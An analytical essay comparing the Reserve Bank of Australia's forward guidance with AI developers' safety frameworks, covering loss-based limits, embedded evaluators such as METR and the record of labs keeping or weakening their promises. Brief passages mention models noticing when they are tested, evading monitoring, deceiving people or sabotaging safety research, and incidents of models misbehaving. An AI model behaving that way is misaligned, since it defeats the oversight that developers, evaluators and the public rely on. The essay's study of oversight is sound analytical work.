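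The table follows the wording through the timeline in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance*.

| Date | What the bank announced |
|---|---|
| 19 March 2020 | No increase until there is progress towards full employment and the bank is confident that inflation will stay between 2 and 3 percent |
| 3 November 2020 | No increase expected "for at least three years"; interest rate and yield target both cut to 0.1 percent |
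| 2 February 2021 | Conditions for an increase not expected "until 2024 at the earliest" |
| 6 July 2021 | Conditions not met before 2024 in the bank's "central scenario" |
| 2 November 2021 | Yield target ended; an increase before 2024 now possible |
| 3 May 2022 | First increase, of 0.25 points |

Strictly, the guidance was a condition plus a forecast. The bank would not raise rates until inflation settled between 2 and 3 percent, which it expected to take until 2024. But the year was easier to remember than the condition, and many Australians heard a promise that rates would not rise before 2024. The bank had considered explaining the uncertainty more fully, but decided against it for fear that this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect.

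The yield target came closer to a real commitment, and it made the date sound firmer. From October 2020 it applied to a bond that matured in April 2024. Philip Lowe, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in March 2021 that the bank was not considering removing the target. According to its *Review of the Yield Target*, the bank never mentioned that it might end the target before the bond matured.

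Markets had begun to doubt the date by then. Early in 2021, other three-year interest rates rose above the yield target because traders had started to expect the bank to raise rates before 2024. The bank could hold down the yield on one bond by buying it, and by the end it owned about 60 percent of that bond, but the purchases had less and less effect on expectations or borrowing costs.

On 27 October 2021 new figures showed inflation at 3 percent, and 2.1 percent without the most volatile prices. The bank's board was due to meet six days later. Lowe could buy bonds to defend a target the board might soon drop, or he could stay out of the market. He stayed out, and traders took this as a sign that the target was finished. Between Thursday morning and Friday afternoon the bond's yield rose from 0.24 to 0.77 percent. The board ended the target the following Tuesday.

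When the bank raised its interest rate in May 2022, it judged that its stated conditions had been met. Many people still thought it had broken a promise, and the bank acknowledged "considerable reputational damage". It also expected to lose one to two billion Australian dollars on the bonds it had bought to defend the target.

Keeping the promise for longer would probably have been worse for the country. Orphanides (2023), in a study for an outside review, concluded that the bank had already been too slow to remove this support as inflation rose. The timing of the exit is easier to criticise, because the bank could have dropped the target with little disruption in September 2021, when the bond's yield was around 0.01 percent for most of the month, far below the target. The bank now accepts that an earlier end would have been better.

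### Which AI announcements are commitments

Safety frameworks mix forecasts and commitments too, often in one document. Here is how some current announcements compare.

| Announcement | Forecast or commitment? | Does crossing the line require action? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Commitment | Yes |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | Commitment | Yes, to publish reports and do security work, but not to stop |
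| Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead | Commitment that depends on rivals | Yes, if there is clear evidence of the lead |
| Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals | Stated intention, close to a forecast | No |
| OpenAI's safeguards for High and Critical models | Commitment with a published exception | Yes, unless OpenAI uses the exception |
| Google DeepMind's protocols | Intention that may depend on what others adopt | Not firmly |

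The commitments mostly concern safeguards and reports. Promises to stop or wait carry conditions that the developer judges for itself.

Listeners can easily mistake a revisable promise for a binding one, as happened with Anthropic's original promise to pause. Some employees told Oliver Habryka that it bound them to a mast, which describes an Odyssean commitment, but the text let Anthropic revise it.

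A forecast about AI can also have an effect its author doesn't want. When Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might soon meet its research threshold, a rival could expect Anthropic to start the required security work. The rival could also conclude that automated research was closer than it had thought, and speed up. American forecasters reacted in this second way when they took signals of higher interest rates as good news about the economy.

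### Early proxies and unheard exceptions

Developers also rely on proxies, because nobody can safely measure whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon. Anthropic's quick biology tests gave an early signal, similar to the one unemployment gave the Bank of England. The Bank responded by looking at many indicators instead of one, and Anthropic did much the same in 2024 when it gave up tests fixed in advance.

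Such a change usually makes the announcer's decisions better but harder for rivals to predict. AI developers also have more temptation to move a threshold than the British and American central banks did, because an early crossing released the banks from a promise but would oblige a developer to accept new burdens, perhaps for a harmless model. A developer that expects early crossings could attach a moderate response to the proxy, such as switching on filters, and stop only on stronger evidence. Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 in May 2025 worked roughly like this.

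Exceptions to a promise are a different problem, because rivals will read them even if the public doesn't. Australian traders doubted the 2024 date long before the bank gave it up, and rival developers probably start doubting a promise just as early. No market price would reveal those doubts, so a developer could keep honouring a promise months after its competitors stopped believing it.

The public and politicians are more likely to hear the promise without its conditions, and to feel deceived when the developer uses them. A developer that plays down an exception to make its promise sound stronger repeats the Australian bank's mistake. It would do better to announce the exception as prominently as the promise, and to settle in advance who decides whether to use it. The Australian board had never discussed in detail what to do if its target lost credibility quickly, and its governor ended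 up deciding within a few days.

### A promise tested only once

The Fed had a good record of explaining its ordinary decisions. Campbell and colleagues found that from 1996 to 2007 it signalled about 80 percent of its departures from its usual behaviour at least a quarter in advance. But investors could not learn much from that record about whether the Fed would keep an unusual promise several years ahead, which would be tested only once. A developer's promise to stop at a distant threshold has the same drawback, and rivals have to decide how to act before they see whether the developer keeps it.

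Shorter promises come due more often. The Reserve Bank of Australia announced a separate bond-buying programme in phases of a few months, explained before each decision what it would consider, and ended the programme fairly smoothly. A developer could similarly promise specific safeguards for its next model, report whether it had delivered them, and then make a new promise for the following model.

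How much rivals learn from this depends on how demanding the promises are. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be an opportunist or to always keep its word. An opportunist keeps a modest promise 80 percent of the time and a promise to stop only 10 percent of the time. The rival then puts the chance that the developer will stop at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent, which is below the two thirds needed for restraint in the earlier assurance game.

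An opportunist has a 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, chance of keeping five modest promises in a row. After seeing five kept promises, the rival thinks it about 75 percent likely that the developer always keeps its word, and about 78 percent likely that it will stop. That is enough for the rival to hold back too. But if the promises are so easy that even an opportunist would keep them all, the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer will stop stays at 55 percent, however many promises the developer keeps.

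## Can rivals tell when a threshold has been reached?

A rival that believes a developer's promise to act at a threshold still has to find out when the developer's models reach it. Inflation is easy to track because statistics offices collect the prices and publish the figure on a date known in advance. By contrast, AI developers mostly test their own models, choose the tests and decide how much of the results to publish.

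Competitors can test a model once it is on sale, as METR does with public models. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Testing after release may also be too late, because the developer may already be using the model to speed up its own research. To learn in time that a threshold has been crossed, a rival needs either a common metric that developers publish early or an observer it trusts inside the other company.

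### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is the leading candidate for a common number. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, testers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next and drop the minus sign. The loss is the average of these values. If the model gave the right token a 25 percent chance, the loss on that token is 1.39. At 50 percent the loss is 0.69, and at 90 percent it is 0.11.

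Perplexity is another way to express loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also describe loss as a measure of compression, because better predictions let a computer store a text in less space.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), he argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared measures was more urgent.

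*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from about 37 to 45 percent. As the loss fell by this seemingly small amount, the models learned to converse fluently, then to do expert-level cybersecurity work, and most recently to obtain results on open mathematical problems.

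Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and better at noticing when someone is testing them. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of overseers reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

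Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A limit of 0.70, for instance, would be as easy to remember as a 2 percent inflation target, and developers would not have to agree on how much help with a weapon is "significant". But it would determine only when to stop. The condition for resuming still has no number, and the commenter Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

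The number is also only a proxy for danger, as unemployment was for economic slack in Britain. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's window is an extrapolation from a few models, so the dangerous abilities could appear before or well after it.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

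The most serious problem with using loss as a measure is that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Much of a model's skill at science and programming comes from this stage. Kaplan's examples (listed in oaoage, 2026, *Anthropic の研究*) compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

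| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher in capability.

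A limit on loss would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He estimated that models with the same loss improved 52 percent as fast as the best models of this type (range 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, which he thought far from certain, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit (range 16 to 34 months). The delay would probably be shorter, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

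Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the figure through their training setup or the format of the test text. Companies usually tune models to score better on tests, but a company near this limit would want its model to score worse. Stein-Perlman thought a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Others think loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, at least when the developer does not know the test text in advance.

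Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. This concern has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

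These objections are strong enough to rule out a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan also wants to combine measures. He wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Their positions are closer than some headlines suggested. To combine measures, however, developers would have to agree on how much weight to give each one, and the result would be harder to use as a focal point than a single number.

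The case for including loss has also become stronger lately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have restrained OpenAI very little through GPT-5.2 but a great deal after that.

### Why the two curves cannot be compared

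Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss with their own code, on their own text and in their own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can therefore compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights. A competitor can see whether Anthropic's loss has begun to fall faster, but not whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI or which company would reach a common limit first.

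David Manheim gave one reason in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), posted the day Pachocki's essay appeared. Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,450, its average is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Under a naive per-token limit, the second company would have to stop while the first could continue with an equally good model.

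Manheim is right about the arithmetic, but testers can easily fix the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. If the passage has 5,000 characters, both models score 0.2. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that such an adjustment would not be hard and that they had not made a specific proposal. Manheim also complained that someone proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave competitors to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. That complaint is harder to dismiss, since a rival that already suspects OpenAI of designing the limit in its own favour would notice the omission.

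Choosing the text is harder. A model best predicts the kind of text it trained on, so one that trained mostly on code will do better on code than on novels. If the test text has leaked into the training data, the loss will be misleadingly low. Even OpenAI's series may have such problems. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it does not correct for the switch to a new way of dividing text that came with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might result from how it was measured, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text for the test. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

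For a fair comparison, one body would need to keep a secret collection of varied text and run every company's models on it. This looks feasible and would require no new science, but companies would have to let an outsider test models they had not announced.

Even without such a body, competitors learned something from the curves that they could not have known before. Anthropic's chart included three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, a model already on sale. A rival that learns this may conclude that Anthropic is being open with it, or that it needs to move faster.

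### Counting computers instead

Some supporters of a slowdown would rather limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say this computing power must be measured so that cutting the total slows progress, even if companies relabel their work to avoid the limit, and so that reasonable experts mostly agree on what counts.

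The simplest rule that meets these conditions is to count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want to exempt some safety and product work, so that companies can use their remaining computers to make models safer, but each exemption gives companies a chance to relabel other work as exempt. They would accept counting some harmless work by mistake in order to miss less of the work that should count. If disputes became too frequent, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety and product work.

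Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing three measures: how the company divides its computing power, the share of AI research that AI performs, and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. The company has published its current figures for all three. These would help a competitor see whether Anthropic had slowed down, if the competitor believed them and both companies sorted their work in the same way.

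### A threshold in words

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to what people fear than loss is, but it is hard to measure. One way to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so the company can do the equivalent of 9 times as much training. A year at double the pace would contain two years of normal progress, which is a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase.

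The company then has to make several judgments:

- It must choose a measure of overall capability.
- It must estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, and also find the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must decide whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. A year in which computing power grew 27-fold and efficiency threefold would also come to 81, but the extra progress would come from chips.
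- It must judge whether the trend is likely to accelerate further.

Well-informed people can disagree at every step of judging whether a threshold has been reached. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds may make sense. In the autumn of 2026, the same evidence supported quite different conclusions.

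| Date | Source | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of that report | The central estimate is just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but more than 2 is plausible |
| 5 November | METR | One set of Anthropic's figures implies 1.97, and the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
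| 6 November | Ajeya Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for investors | Anthropic has met it, judging by the models it expects and its overall progress |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. A competitor that read only the public version would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gave a different reading from most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic, who leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra works at METR but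 had no part in its study and did not see the private evidence.

Anthropic has struggled to recognise acceleration in its own work. Zinner compared successive versions of its investor filing and found that in October the company warned it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, then added a week later that this had already happened. If Anthropic can miss such an acceleration, a competitor with only public evidence has little chance of seeing it in time.

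To avoid this delay, the policy lets Anthropic declare a crossing when it expects the doubling, before observing it. Rivals get an earlier warning but have less evidence to check, because a forecast depends on data about future models that the company has reason to keep secret. By contrast, a limit on loss would measure danger poorly, but two honest testers could agree on whether a model had crossed it.

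### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, the third of Amodei's principles, can see evidence that a developer can't publish, and can report what it means. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. The company explained that some information could help malicious users and that other information, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators should know how tests can go wrong and should hold no shares in the company they assess.

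OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and describes the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well but did not fulfil Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with other organisations on different terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
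| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| Company's control | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR is on both lists. An evaluator working inside competing companies could apply the same tests to each, somewhat like the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. It could tell each company that the other had stayed within a limit without revealing the figures. Neither company has announced such an arrangement, and both would have to trust METR not to pass on their secrets.

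Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to say whether they find the redactions justified, and whether the redacted material affects any disagreement they have with the company. A competitor can therefore at least learn whether something important is missing.

Cotra is wary of calling any of this auditing. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules, but AI companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Access lets an evaluator see more of the evidence, but it does not settle how much evidence would be enough.

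### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

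METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold is a doubling, so METR could not tell whether Anthropic had reached it, even after an unusually close inspection.

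The result also depends on choices that a competitor might make differently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the test results give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but much less confident in its guess that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it.

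Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list in general terms the important evidence it could not discuss. That evidence included forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

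That reason is sensible, but the details that would let a competitor check METR's conclusion are often the same ones that would help it catch up. OpenAI or Google DeepMind can learn from the report that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up a lot, that AI is probably the main cause, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, but they have to take METR's word for most of it. The conclusion also gives them more reason to race than to hold back, because it concerns how fast Anthropic is moving and not whether it would stop.

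METR's assessments deserve some trust, because it has criticised Anthropic in public more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but disputed how clearly they had stayed below the threshold.

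How much that agreement should reassure a rival depends on how likely METR would have been to detect a higher risk. Suppose a rival is 70 percent sure before the review that the risk is low, and METR would agree with Anthropic 95 percent of the time if the risk is low. If METR would also agree 60 percent of the time when the risk is high, its agreement raises the rival's confidence only to 79 percent. If METR would miss a high risk only 10 percent of the time, its agreement would raise that confidence to 96 percent. Better detection methods would therefore increase rivals' trust more than additional reviews that miss the same risks.

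## Have developers done what they announced?

A rival that can't inspect a developer's latest models can still check whether the developer kept its earlier promises. Since 2023, developers have promised to publish documents, to test their models, and to hold back when the tests find something dangerous. Up to August 2026, they kept the easier promises more often than the harder ones, but a few companies broke even the easiest.

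### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Nobody set up a way to check these promises, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored each case separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

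The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies did best, at 92 percent, on watermarking and other ways to trace AI-made images and sound, but half of them made no such models and mostly got these points by default. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

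The scores measure what outsiders could confirm, which is roughly what a rival could confirm. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. The companies had not promised to publish most of the relevant information, and secrecy about security can be sensible.

The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the next eight scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were already closer to the early signatories' ordinary business. If so, their higher scores are not evidence that signing changed what they did.

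### The February 2025 deadline

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it only requires seeing whether each company published a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025. Twenty companies signed, including four that joined later. The table sorts them using METR's list, which dates from well after the deadline.

| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
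| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

xAI had only a draft in February 2025. It covered future models "not currently in development" and did not explain how xAI would choose its safeguards. The company promised a revised version within three months, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that it missed that date too. xAI (2025) published the full framework on 20 August, six months after the summit.

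The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies, used a stricter count and got a worse result. It graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

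The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C-plus overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. More than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework. Mistral objected that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

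The index also describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as mostly in operation, and OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as still being put into practice. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own survey answer, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify such claims.

A company can also meet the deadline with a document that promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing, which makes it hard to tell later whether a company kept its word. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced changes between versions of the frameworks and found that three quarters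 of them weakened or removed a commitment.

### Promises to test

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no safety report, although it had said in its draft framework that it would share test results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded thresholds in the draft, and that the final version dropped them. xAI could argue that the draft never applied to Grok 4, since it covered only models not yet in development. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". His criticism is one of the few public signs that people at one AI company check whether another follows the usual practices.

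Google's case is less clear. Its framework requires new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, that the group asked Google for the new safety tests of its updated Deep Think. A Google spokesperson first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had run additional tests and found the update safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model.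 If Google did run the additional tests, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders could not confirm this.

xAI's final framework contained an unusually precise promise. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could spot the apparent breach almost at once. With a threshold such as "significant" help, they might have argued about it for months.

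### What developers did at their thresholds

Developers have said several times that a model had reached a threshold or that they could not rule it out. The table lists three such cases, along with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability even though no threshold required the restriction.

| Developer and danger | Date | What it had promised | What it did | What a rival did |
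|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological weapons | May 2025 | ASL-3 filters and security | Switched on both for Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI took a similar step eight weeks later |
| OpenAI, biological weapons | July 2025 | Safeguards for "High" capability | Applied them to ChatGPT agent, then to the GPT-5 series | xAI released Grok 4 that month without a safety report |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | February 2026 | Safeguards for "High" capability, though their extent is disputed | Added filters and limited access to GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its policy that month |
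| Anthropic, cyberattacks | April 2026 | Nothing specific | Gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | OpenAI's Sol later came under government restrictions |

Anthropic started preparing its ASL-3 protections before any model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began while its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, Anthropic says, only Opus 4 got the new protections. Sonnet 4 stayed under the older standard, which relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and on security against opportunistic thieves. Critics objected mainly to the text of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company had eased in the month of the release so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

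Anthropic's and OpenAI's models probably became good at biology at about the same time, and each company followed its own framework. A less likely explanation is that OpenAI treated its models as High in biology because Anthropic had acted first. The companies may also have shared information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that its members had used it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum did not disclose which companies had shared information or what it was about.

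#### OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet this threshold, but it expected a model to reach it soon.

GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and an attack on a simulated computer network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered the tests too artificial to prove that the model was High, but it could no longer rule this out, so it treated the model as High to be safe.

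Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for ordinary programming immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets other software run the model automatically, and reserved the riskiest security work for vetted professionals.

The Midas Project alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that a High rating in cybersecurity also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this.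 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning from the start, but it explained that meaning only in the report that accompanied the release. A rival reading the framework in January could reasonably have expected more. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had warned that compliance with such commitments can be very open to interpretation, and discussed turning the commitments into specific controls that a reviewer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised outside audits that could have settled the matter.

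#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of them, in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

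Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software first. No threshold in its policy required this restriction, because the company had removed cyberattacks from the policy two months earlier.

The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The Commerce Department then kept it and other models off the market until July. Much of the later caution about Sol may therefore be due to the government rather than Anthropic's example. OpenAI had also been vetting users of its best hacking model since February, so the two companies adopted similar restrictions without sharing a threshold.

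### Cheap promises or changed conduct

One reading of these cases is that developers keep the promises that cost them little. Anthropic's filters were fairly cheap to run, and OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.3-Codex to most of its customers. Developers have been much less reliable about promises to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause alone. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause, but none offered to go first. They supported it only if well-funded competitors in several countries stopped at the same time and could verify it.

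How burdensome a promise is helps predict whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind will keep it, but this explanation is too generous to some other companies. A safety framework takes a few people a few months to write, yet Mistral and Zhipu AI never published one. xAI missed its own deadline and then released a model that appeared to breach its new limit. With companies outside the leading three, rivals also have to judge whether they take such promises seriously at all.

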